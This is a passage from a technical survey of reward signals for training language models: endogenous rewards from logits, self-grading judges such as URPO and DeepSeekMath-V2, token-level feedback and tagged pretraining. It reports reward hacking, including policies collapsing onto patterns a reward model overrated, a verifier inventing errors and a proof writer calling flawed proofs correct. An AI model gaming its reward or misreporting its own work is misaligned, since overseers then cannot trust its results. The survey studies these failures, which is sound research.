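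The first theorem limits how far the preference probabilities predicted by the endogenous reward can be from those of the true reward. The limit is αHε / 2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. If α is 1, the answer has 100 tokens and ε is 0.01 (an error of about 1%), the limit is 0.5. Where the true probability of preferring an answer is 0.9, the endogenous reward might then put it at 0.4. At 200 tokens the limit reaches 1, which rules out nothing. Real models surely make errors larger than 1% on some rare token, so the theorem offers little assurance about long answers.

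The second theorem compares a model that imitates text with the same model after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. When an imitating model makes a small mistake early on, the passage can become unlike anything in its training data, which leads to more mistakes. Li and colleagues prove that the imitator's true reward falls short of the expert writers' by at most an amount proportional to H²ε. After the reinforcement learning, the limit is proportional to Hε. Doubling the answer length, H, quadruples the first limit but only doubles the second.

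With the constants from the proof and the same numbers as before, the imitator could lose up to 71 points out of a possible 100, and the retrained policy at most 2. Both numbers are upper limits, so the imitator's real shortfall may be far below 71, and the theorem doesn't prove that it is larger than the retrained policy's. The proof also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy exactly.

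According to Li and colleagues, the gain can't be repeated. The new policy is already the best one for the reward it learned from, so extracting another reward from it and training again would change nothing.

The total reward is the log-probability of the answer plus a constant, so a policy that maximizes it with no penalty always writes the single most probable answer. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for single tokens. The paper calls the result triviality bias, because in creative writing the most probable words tend to be stock phrases.

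### Tests of the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues first tested whether the endogenous reward could pick the better of two answers, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the RM-Bench benchmark it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four models trained on preferences. Asking the same Qwen model whether each answer was good, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score, gave 64.6%. The lead came mostly from chat, where the endogenous reward scored 84.7% and the next best method 71.2%. In mathematics it scored 56.7%, slightly below the yes-or-no question, and on the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. In a later test, reported in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), it scored 61.3%, below the yes-or-no question at 66.8% and the best trained reward model at 70.0%.

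The score in these experiments differed from the one in the theorems. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that early tokens influence the rest of the answer. On RM-Bench, the weight shrank by 7% per token until it reached a floor, so each token from the fiftieth on counted only 3% as much as the first. Such a score depends mainly on how an answer begins. The weighting also keeps the values from canceling, so the total is no longer the log-probability plus a constant.

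Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow instructions, so its success doesn't show that pretraining alone produces a good reward.

Another experiment showed that a prompt can change what the endogenous reward favors. The researchers told the model to judge as an expert in academia, business, literature and art, or entertainment. Each of the four versions did best on preferences from its own field. The academic version chose correctly on 76.9% of academic questions and 52.6% of entertainment questions, while the entertainment version chose correctly on 72.1% of entertainment questions and 30.4% of academic ones. A reward model with a scalar head usually has to be retrained for such a change.

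Finally, Li and colleagues used the reward to train a policy. They froze one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compute the reward and trained another with GRPO on mathematics problems, without using the solutions. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Most of the gain came from two of the benchmarks, and the AIME 2024 score rose only from 19.0 to 20.4.

In the one printed example, the original model invents Python output and gets lost in it, while the trained model solves the problem in a few clear steps. This fits the idea that training made the model stay with its more probable lines of reasoning. It's hard to say more, because the results include no comparison with a policy trained on checked answers. The experiment also used two copies of the weights, one frozen and one learning, so although the reward was built into the pretrained model, it was still computed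 separately from the policy during training.

Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of reward after supervised fine-tuning, and their version of Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved from an average of 44.1 to 48.9 across six mathematics benchmarks. Most writing scores rose by one to three points, but the score for continuing stories and similar tasks fell from 85.8 to 84.7.

### When the training text is flawed

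The endogenous reward is high for whatever is common in the training text. Suppose 60% of the pages that answer some question repeat a myth, and 40% give the correct answer. A model that has learned these proportions assigns the myth a log-probability of −0.51 and the correct answer −0.92, so the myth gets the higher reward. Before further training, the model repeats the myth 60% of the time, but a policy that maximized the reward would repeat it every time.

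Two years earlier, Rafailov and colleagues had used similar examples to explain why preferences are necessary, since how often something appears in the text is a poor guide to its value. A model should be able to identify a misconception that half the population believes without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject. A coding assistant should be able to identify common programming mistakes but write code like the rare excellent programmer.

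Inverse reinforcement learning cannot detect this problem because it assumes that the writers chose well, so it interprets a widespread error as something they valued. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the same reading of logits, describes the recovered reward as capturing the "logical consistency of the data". Even if that is right, a large body of text can be consistent and wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for false or harmful statements that match its training, and so strengthen its own biases. They suggest adding occasional corrections from people or rules.

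There are two other ways to respond. One is to choose the experts more carefully by taking the reward from a model fine-tuned on good demonstrations. The other is to subtract a less specialized model's score for the same text, so that only the difference counts as reward.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, did both. They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations and saved a copy of each halfway through. The reward for a token was its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the saved copy. Subtracting the saved copy's log-probability also solved a problem with length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers their sum, and a policy that maximizes that sum learns to stop early. Training on the difference further improved all four fine-tuned models.

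Wang and colleagues kept the log-probability and added a correction. They compared a specialist model, fine-tuned on good writing, with the general model it came from. A token gets extra reward if the specialist assigns it a higher probability than the general model does, and the extra shrinks as the specialist's probability approaches 1. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the general model gives it 0.1, the extra is 0.7 × log 3 = 0.77 in the simplest version. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.1 × log 1.8 = 0.06.

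In a test of the correction, three other language models marked the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The plain endogenous reward scored these sentences slightly lower on average than ordinary ones and placed only 20.7% of them among its top choices. The correction raised this to 35.8%. The judges had biases of their own, but the result supports the suspicion that good writing is often not the most probable writing. Using the correction without the plain log-probability made the policy much worse, so probability was still useful.

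Both corrections resemble DPO's ratio of policy to reference model, but they rely on demonstrations, whereas DPO relies on people marking which of two answers is better. People comparing answers can reject a common myth, but any error that the demonstrators share still goes into the reward.

### Scoring an answer by the user's likely reply

One can also score an answer by the probability the model assigns to a happy reply, rather than to the answer itself. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, start from the observation that people react to what they are told. If somebody asks for an explanation of quantum theory for a five-year-old and gets a textbook definition, they are more likely to complain than to say thanks. A chat model has been trained on many conversations and should have learned this pattern.

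The researchers wrote 30 satisfied and 30 dissatisfied replies, divided equally among three topics: whether the answer made sense, whether it was interesting and whether it followed the instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" is one of the satisfied replies, and "That makes no sense!" is its counterpart. Given the prompt and the answer, the model computes the log-probability of each reply as the user's next message, without generating any of them. The reward for a topic is the average log-probability of the satisfied replies minus that of the dissatisfied ones, and the final score is the average over the three topics. If the satisfied replies average −12 on every topic and the dissatisfied ones −15, the answer scores 3.

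With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, this method picked the better answer 66.4% of the time on average over eight sets of preference data. The same model was right 56.3% of the time when scoring answers by their own log-probability. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 54.7% using only the satisfied replies and 57.5% using only the dissatisfied ones. Subtracting may help because the probability of a reply depends on many things besides the quality of the answer, such as the tone of the conversation, and these affect both kinds of reply alike.

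Zhang and colleagues then had the policy generate several answers to each of 100,000 prompts, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct served as both policy and scorer, with no human preference labels. Its length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, but the rate for Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell from 29.7% to 28.8%.

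The scores improved when the scoring model was first trained to respond as the user. The researchers took 100,000 written critiques of answers, had GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrase them as a user's own reactions, and fine-tuned the scorer to produce those reactions. Llama's accuracy rose to 71.0%. With this scorer, both policies reached a win rate of about 34%. But the critiques came from outside evaluators, so the reward no longer depended only on what the model had already learned.

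A conventional reward model, ArmoRM, still did better. It learned from about a million labeled pairs and brought the Llama policy to 41.4% in the same kind of training. The follow-up method also measures user satisfaction rather than correctness, and a user who doesn't know the right answer may well thank the model for a wrong one.

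## The case for one model that both answers and grades

A developer can ask a language model whether an answer is good instead of estimating how a user would reply. Such a generative judge needs only a prompt, so the policy can judge its own answers. Supporters of self-grading argue that a frozen reward model falls behind as the policy improves, whereas a model that learns to answer and grade can get better at both.

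### Turning a verdict into a number

The quickest method is to compute a score from the model's next-token probabilities, without having it write anything. In *IPO* (Implicit Preference Optimization), Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) showed a model a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is 0.75. In one example, a correct program for computing Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67, and the same program with a wrong line added scored 0.35.

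A judge can also write out a score. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a five-point scale. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, being useful, being clear and well organized, and showing expert knowledge. The judge writes a short justification and then the total, which a program extracts. The score can vary between attempts, so Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per answer.

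A single rating on a five-point scale often can't separate two answers. Garg and colleagues compared such ratings with the probability a model assigns to "Yes", using RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one is known to be better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the better answer higher in 77.7% of pairs using the probability of "Yes", but in only 49.8% using the five-point scale. On that scale it often gave both answers the same rating, which counted as a mistake.

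A third option is to have the judge choose between two answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) prompts the judge to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore the answers' order and length, and end with a label for the winner. DPO can train directly on the winner and loser as a preference pair. For reinforcement learning, the choice must be converted into a number. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the online retailer Shopee does this with a separate judge of 8 billion weights. The judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, and the reward is 1 if the policy's answer is at least as good and 0 if it is worse.

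The judge can reason before it chooses, but this doesn't always make it a better source of reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares short-story judges trained to reason first with judges trained to output only a choice. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the reference labels. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, policies trained with the choice-only judges reached a higher peak rating.

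That result has limits. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, and the ratings came from a larger model that, like the judges that looked better, gave only a choice, so it may have shared their preferences. A check with another model on 80 pairs of stories was inconclusive. The result is still a reason not to assume that the more accurate judge on a benchmark will train the better policy.

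### Using what the model already knows

A generative judge uses the output layer from pretraining, which already assigns probabilities to "Yes", "4" and "A", whereas a scalar head starts with random weights. The judge can also use what the model has learned about the subject, such as the first few Fibonacci numbers.

DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model with no scoring layer, averaged 87.0 on RewardBench, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The best version of GPT-4o scored 86.7. Taking a majority vote over six verdicts raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 89.6. DeepSeek also used voting when it had the model give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions.

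However, a model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at grading it. Garg and colleagues found that models specialized in mathematics were worse judges than general chat models. They suspect that training these models to write long solutions made them less able to follow an instruction to reply "Yes" or "No". The wording of the grading question matters too. When the researchers used questions meant for other subjects, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.2% to 21.5%.

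Garg and colleagues then used the "Yes" score for training. The chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and graded them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. The model's average on five benchmarks rose from 53.5 to 54.4, compared with 53.1 when a separate Skywork reward model chose the pairs. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the separate reward model did better, 14.9 to 13.2. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small could be chance. The model also finished grading before its training began, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge changes along with the policy.

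### Self-rewarding in rounds

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University had a model grade its own answers over several rounds. They argued that human preference data limits a frozen reward model, which then limits the policy. If one model did both jobs, training it to follow instructions might also make it a better judge, because judging an answer is also an instruction-following task.

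The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model write evaluations of answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations that agreed with the human ranking. Adding judging to the training did not make the model noticeably worse at answering. It won 30.5% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned only on answers and lost 30.9%.

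In each round, another model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each and graded them on the five-point scale. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. DPO on these pairs produced the next model, which wrote and graded the answers for the following round. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

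The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues report that its judging also improved. But the model did not get better at mathematics or logical reasoning, and they concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge a solution one step at a time.

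In these experiments the judge changed only between rounds. It graded a whole batch of answers with fixed weights, and DPO then updated those weights without further grading.

### How URPO trains both roles at once

In *URPO* (Unified Reward & Policy Optimization), Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the judge change with every update. They work for Moore Threads, a Chinese maker of graphics chips. They use the term "competence mismatch" for the problem that a frozen reward model doesn't improve along with the policy it judges. They also point out that preference data usually trains only the reward model, and instruction data only the policy.

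URPO formats all its training data as prompts, so GRPO can train the model on everything in a single loop. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the source of the reward depends on the kind of data.

For a mathematics or programming problem, the response is a solution, and rules check whether it is correct.

For preference data, the prompt contains a question and two or more existing answers, with an instruction to score them all. The response is a list of scores. The reward is Kendall's τ, which measures how well the order of these scores matches the known ranking:

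τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four answers form six pairs. If the model's scores order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, the reward is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. With only two answers, the reward is 1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong order and 0 for a tie. The model thus learns to grade the same way it learns mathematics, by trying several responses and reinforcing the better ones.

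Open instructions, such as a request for a letter, have neither a correct answer nor a known ranking. The model writes eight answers, and the training program puts all eight into one scoring prompt. The model reads this prompt and writes eight scores, which become the rewards. Suppose one answer gets 8 points, six get 6 and one gets 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are 2 for the best answer, −2 for the worst and 0 for the rest.

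If the model gave every answer two more points, the advantages would be the same. Becoming equally more lenient toward all answers therefore doesn't affect training, but starting to favor the wrong kind of answer does.

A model trained on its own bad grades would learn to answer badly, so Lu and colleagues used only preference data and problems with checkable answers for the first 100 training steps. They added open-ended instructions after that, once the model had learned something about grading.

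### URPO against a separate judge

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they trained a separate generative judge on preference data, using the same kind of scoring prompt, and used it to supply the rewards for open instructions. The URPO model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, and averaged 35.66 on six mathematics benchmarks. The policy with the separate judge scored 42.24 on AlpacaEval and 32.66 in mathematics, and the policy with a scalar-head reward model scored 36.40 and 32.08.

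The researchers repeated the comparison from three other starting points:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in reasoning | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

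URPO was better at following instructions in all four cases, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B looks less impressive next to the untrained base model, which already scored 41.61. Training with the separate judge had hardly improved that score.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret, because both arrangements used rules to reward answers to mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues suggest that practice in grading also improved the model's reasoning. That would explain the three-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B, but with the other starting models the difference ranged from a small loss to a one-point gain. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the lead with Qwen2.5-7B is about 2.6 more problems solved out of 60.

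URPO also depends on a capable starting model. Training was unstable with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's performance collapsed, so the researchers switched to a version with extra training in reasoning.

Lu and colleagues also report that URPO produced a better judge than the one it replaced, scoring 85.15 on RewardBench against 83.55. But the model that scored 85.15 was trained on equal parts preference data and checkable problems, with no open instructions, so it never graded its own answers during training. It scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The model trained on all three kinds of data scored 44.84 there, but the paper doesn't give its RewardBench score.

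Another variant, trained on preference data and open instructions without checkable problems, comes closer to testing self-grading. It scored 84.70 on RewardBench, so grading its own answers didn't ruin its ability to judge. It also scored 43.11 on AlpacaEval, but its mathematics average was only 28.58.

The separate judge had trained only on preference data, while the model that scored 85.15 had also trained on mathematics and programming problems. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra training might help a separate judge too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 1.6-point lead came from sharing weights.

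URPO removes the separate reward model, but it still needs preference data, which records which answers are better. A model trained only on checkable problems and its own grades scored 62.39 on RewardBench, not far above the base model's 57.22. Alibaba's own chat version of the model scored 78.50.

### The 2019 failure, seven years on

Ziegler and colleagues blamed their failed attempt at sharing weights on having far fewer human labels than training episodes. URPO avoids this imbalance partly by controlling its training mix. The best overall results came from equal parts of preference data, checkable problems and open instructions, which kept the model training on both answering and grading. URPO also used five public preference datasets and had no randomly initialized layer to train. Lu and colleagues changed all of this at once, along with the base model and the algorithm, so their success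 doesn't show which change made the difference.

Ziegler and colleagues had also hoped that a reward model would be harder to exploit if it improved along with the policy. URPO's experiments don't settle this, because Lu and colleagues compared URPO only with frozen reward models and used GPT-4o instead of people to evaluate the answers to open instructions. A proper test would have people check the answers that the model rates highly late in a long run, and would include a separate reward model that developers retrain as the policy changes.

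Sharing weights also makes the judge exactly as large as the policy. This avoids the problem NVIDIA had with policies that outgrew their reward models, but it rules out using a larger judge. Raychev and colleagues trained a policy of 4 billion weights with judges of different sizes that output only a choice. The policy's rating, averaged over its five best points in training, was 1,467 with a judge of its own size and 1,630 with a judge of 14 billion weights. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 72% of comparisons. The caveats about their learned evaluator apply here too, but the result suggests that developers of small models in particular may get a weaker policy by giving up a larger judge.

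### Learning to check one's own proofs

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them automatically. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge, which they call a verifier, to check proofs. It looks for errors in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

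Shao and colleagues trained the verifier with reinforcement learning on proofs that mathematicians had scored. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs, so giving 0.5 to a proof they had scored 0 earned 0.5. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing errors. To address this, the researchers trained a second judge to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judge's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate.

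The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues also wanted this model to check its own work. But when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

They solved this by rewarding honest assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

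The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's and on how accurate its written analysis is. A worthless proof earns a total reward of 0 if the model gives it full marks, and 0.24 if the model gives it 0 and describes the flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing errors before it finishes.

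The verifier and the proof writer shared weights only between stages of training. In each round, Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier, then trained the proof writer starting from the verifier's weights. The proof writer's rewards during training came from the verifier rather than its own assessments. The researchers then combined both skills in one model, which became the starting point for the next verifier.

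As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used further checks to confirm the errors it reported. A proof got a low score if enough confirmed reports agreed on that score, and a score of 1 if no run found a genuine error. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

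The final model both wrote and checked proofs. With a lot of computing time, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with human experts assessing the proofs. One set of weights can therefore hold both skills, but the method still relied on a separately trained verifier to make the model's assessments honest.

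### Larger models and a return to separate judges

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a method closer to URPO, in which the policy acts as the judge while it learns both jobs. The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, over 200 times as many as Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek used this method to train specialized models, and the final model then learned from more than ten of them. The paper describes the joint training in a single paragraph with no measurements. That paragraph shows that a leading developer found the method practical at this scale, but it doesn't compare the method with using a separate judge.

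One model can also do part of the grading without giving the verdicts. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the same policy solves problems and writes the criteria for grading the reasoning, and it gets a different reward for each role.

Five of the seven people who wrote *Self-Rewarding Language Models* have also worked on a method that gives the judge its own weights. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) calls it RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. RLLM first trains a reasoning model to judge, using verdicts that a program can check. This judge then compares several of the policy's answers at a time, and its comparisons become the rewards.

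Aggarwal and colleagues report that RLLM did better than both scalar-head reward models and rule-based checkers on math and physics problems and on following instructions. A judge trained on answers from the policy it was going to grade produced better policies than one trained on other answers. It also did better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that was prompted to judge without this training.

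This supports part of the argument for self-grading, that a judge should adapt to the answers the policy actually writes. But RLLM achieves this with two sets of weights, by choosing suitable answers to train the judge on.

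## The case for training on annotated text with no reward model

Most of the methods so far use a judgment of the whole answer, and the training algorithm then has to assign credit or blame to individual words. A developer could instead collect judgments on particular words, or write the judgments into the training text and train the model by next-token prediction, as in pretraining.

### Objecting to a single word

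OpenAI's 2020 summarization system converted people's preferences into a score for a whole summary, then used reinforcement learning to turn those scores into changes in token probabilities. One objection from the same year is that this is needlessly indirect, because a language model picks one token at a time and people's complaints are often about particular tokens. A reader who sees "Paris, the capital of Canada" can point to the mistake. Their preference is already about next-token probabilities, since they want "Canada" to be less probable after "Paris, the capital of".

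An annotator could highlight the bad tokens, or watch the model write and step in when it goes wrong. The developer would then train the model directly on these annotations.

Stiennon and colleagues had reasons for going beyond imitation, but none of them requires a score for the whole text. Next-token training doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from an unusual synonym. It also teaches the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones and leaves it unprepared for its own mistakes. People could mark individual tokens to separate serious mistakes from trivial ones, and they could mark text the model had written so that it learns from its own mistakes. Careless labeling would still be a problem, but it affects comparisons too.

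The objection assumes that people can judge individual tokens. If a summary leaves out the main point, no single token is wrong, and a score for the whole text is a natural way to record the fault. It is less clear how often fixing such faults requires reinforcement learning. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned only to predict the next token, yet they could write surprisingly good text.

### A horizon of one token

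One reply is that training on marked tokens is still reinforcement learning if each mark serves as a reward, say +1 for a good token and −1 for a bad one, with a KL penalty added. The horizon, which is the number of steps over which the algorithm has to assign credit, would be a single token. For OpenAI it was the length of the summary.

However, shortening the horizon in OpenAI's system would not have produced this method, which also needs a reward at each token. OpenAI's system gave its only score after the last token, so with a horizon of one, the algorithm would have attributed the whole score to that token and left the probabilities of earlier tokens unchanged.

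Marks also cover only the texts that people have read. To mark millions of new answers, a developer needs a model that predicts where people would put the marks. That model would itself be a reward model that scores tokens, like those that other researchers later trained on human labels for spans and steps.

The choice of loss was also unsettled. One option is to raise the log-probability of good tokens and lower that of bad ones, but log-probability has no lower bound. Suppose "Canada" is a bad token with probability p = 0.3. Minimizing log p lowers its logit with a gradient of size 1 − p, or 0.7. When p has fallen to 0.01, the gradient is 0.99, so training pushes hardest against a token the model would almost never write. An alternative called unlikelihood minimizes −log(1 − p). Its gradient has size p, which shrinks from 0.3 to 0.01 as the token becomes less likely. Neither loss specifies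 that the right word was "France", so the annotator would have to supply that separately.

### Keeping the reward model and dropping the policy

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by the writer Gwern, also criticizes the reinforcement learning but proposes the opposite remedy, which is to keep the reward model and remove the policy. The proposal came out of an unsuccessful experiment. From November 2019 to January 2020, Gwern used code that Ziegler and colleagues had released to train a small GPT-2 to write folk tunes in ABC notation, a plain-text format for music.

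Gwern listened to about ten seconds of each of two tunes and chose the better one, getting through roughly 200 pairs an hour. This produced 7,429 ratings over 23 rounds of training, though the true number is somewhat lower because each tie counted as two. A script rated many more pairs when a tune was unplayable or obviously repetitive.

Run after run collapsed when the policy found a pattern that the reward model overrated, often one note repeated to the end of the tune, and wrote almost nothing else. Gwern rated these adversarial samples as losers and retrained the reward model, but the next run collapsed onto a new pattern. A stronger KL penalty only changed how the collapse happened. In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the trained policy's tunes to the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons. That deficit could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

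Gwern mainly suspects there were too few ratings, since Ziegler and colleagues had used many more for summarization. The reward model may also have learned little from the pairs, because Gwern compared unrelated tunes, which differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, while OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same passage. The automatic ratings may also have trained the reward model to detect broken notation instead of good music. So the result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

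The experience did suggest a different use for the reward model. PPO treats it as a black box, generating texts and using only their scores. But a reward model is a neural network, so a program can also compute how a small change in each input number would change the score. Gwern proposes adjusting the input by gradient ascent on the score, instead of adjusting the weights as training normally does.

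The procedure would start with a set of texts and convert each to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It would adjust these numbers step by step until the text's score exceeded the average for the set. The improved texts would replace the old ones, people would rate some of them, and the reward model would learn from the new ratings. A developer who still wanted a model that writes quickly could train one on the improved texts with ordinary next-token prediction.

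Gradient ascent can revise the beginning and end of a text together, whereas a policy generates text from left to right. Gradient ascent would probably still find adversarial samples. But a PPO run took up to a day and usually yielded one such sample, while gradient ascent from many starting points could find several at once, which would give the reward model more examples to train on.

### Why the improved text may not be text

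A serious problem is that the optimized embeddings may not correspond to any words. Each token in the vocabulary has one embedding, and the points between embeddings don't correspond to any token. Suppose the reward model gives a sentence a score of 0.5 with "happy" in one position and 0.6 with "glad", but 3.0 for a point somewhere between the two embeddings. Gradient ascent will move toward that point, but replacing it with the nearest token brings the score back to 0.5 or 0.6. The 3.0 was meaningless because the reward model was trained only on real tokens. Token embeddings can also be so far apart that small steps never get from one to another.

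*∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by adjusting the logits for each position instead of the embeddings. The reward model always reads the token with the highest logit, so its input is real text, but the program computes the gradient as if the input were the full set of probabilities. This method, called the straight-through estimator, lets the score influence tokens that are not yet in the text. If "Canada" has a logit of 1.2 and "France" 1.0, the reward model reads "Canada", but the gradient can raise the logit for "France" until it is the higher of the two and "France" replaces "Canada" in the text.

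The method runs while a model is answering a question and does not change the model's weights. It adds the answer's log-probability to the score, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty, and keeps a changed token only if the answer that follows from it scores higher. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 71.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 70.8% after GRPO training and 70.2% for sampling eight answers and keeping the one with the highest score. On three other mathematics tests, it beat the best-of-eight method by one or two points and was sometimes above GRPO and sometimes below.

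The gradient contains usable information, although the gain over simple selection is small. The method also depends on an outside Skywork reward model, which must use the same vocabulary as the policy.

### Good and bad tags in pretraining

Gwern had also considered putting the rating in the training text. A developer can write the author's name before each poem in the training data, then prompt the model with a name to get that author's style. Gwern doubted that this would work with a label such as "5 stars", because quality is subtler than authorship.

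Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler version with two labels in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A scoring program rated each sentence of the training text, or each line if the text was code. The researchers put a "good" tag before each segment that scored above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the others, leaving 1% of sentences untagged. They then pretrained a model on the tagged text in the usual way. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" tag and set the probability of the "bad" tag to zero.

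Because the training texts are tagged by kind, the model learns from bad text without imitating it later. An insulting forum post still contains grammar and facts, and throwing it away would lose that information.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens for each of three tasks. The classifier Detoxify scored sentences for offensive language, the program Scrubadub counted personal details such as names and addresses, and a third program counted violations of the standard Python style guide. The average toxicity of the model's text fell by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with tagged text.

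The experiments also tested whether feedback could wait until after pretraining. Some models trained on plain text first and received feedback only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. The model trained with tags throughout produced 0.0013 personal details per character, compared with 0.0018 for the best model with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 for the best with feedback in the last tenth. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal details, it needed ten rounds to get as much from the tagged model as it got from a model with late feedback in one round. Even so, the tagged models kept getting worse as the search continued.

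The experiment also compared other ways of using the same scores. Removing the worst documents was nearly as effective as tagging but damaged the model's general abilities on two of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training worked well against offensive language but helped only slightly on the other tasks, and the model trained this way to avoid offensive language became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. This suggests that the missing loss for bad tokens was a real weakness in the case for marking them. Another method weighted each token by its advantage, using a value model that shared all but its last layer with the language model. It reduced unwanted text only slightly and harmed general ability more.

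Tagging mostly preserved general abilities, but the tagged model was worse than an ordinary one at writing working code. A larger weakness is that the same tools tagged the training text and scored the results. If the model had learned to write offensive text that Detoxify misses, measured toxicity would still have fallen.

These results resolve only part of Gwern's doubt, because offensive words and email addresses are much easier to recognize than good music. Despite the paper's title, a separate program, not a person, scored the training text. The program had to score all of it in advance but was not needed when the model generated text.

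### Larger models and more tags

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on text in which harmful content was tagged. Their outside raters were language models and a small classifier trained on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4. The model learns to predict the tag, so the probability it assigns to the tag serves as a warning. During generation, the system favors continuations after which the tag is unlikely. The model's own next-token probabilities therefore provide the grade, although the examples it learned from came from elsewhere.

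Tags combined with filtering, rewritten text and examples of refusals reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%, so the reduction can't be attributed to the tags alone. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) goes further by inserting tags and short written reflections on safety between segments of the pretraining text.

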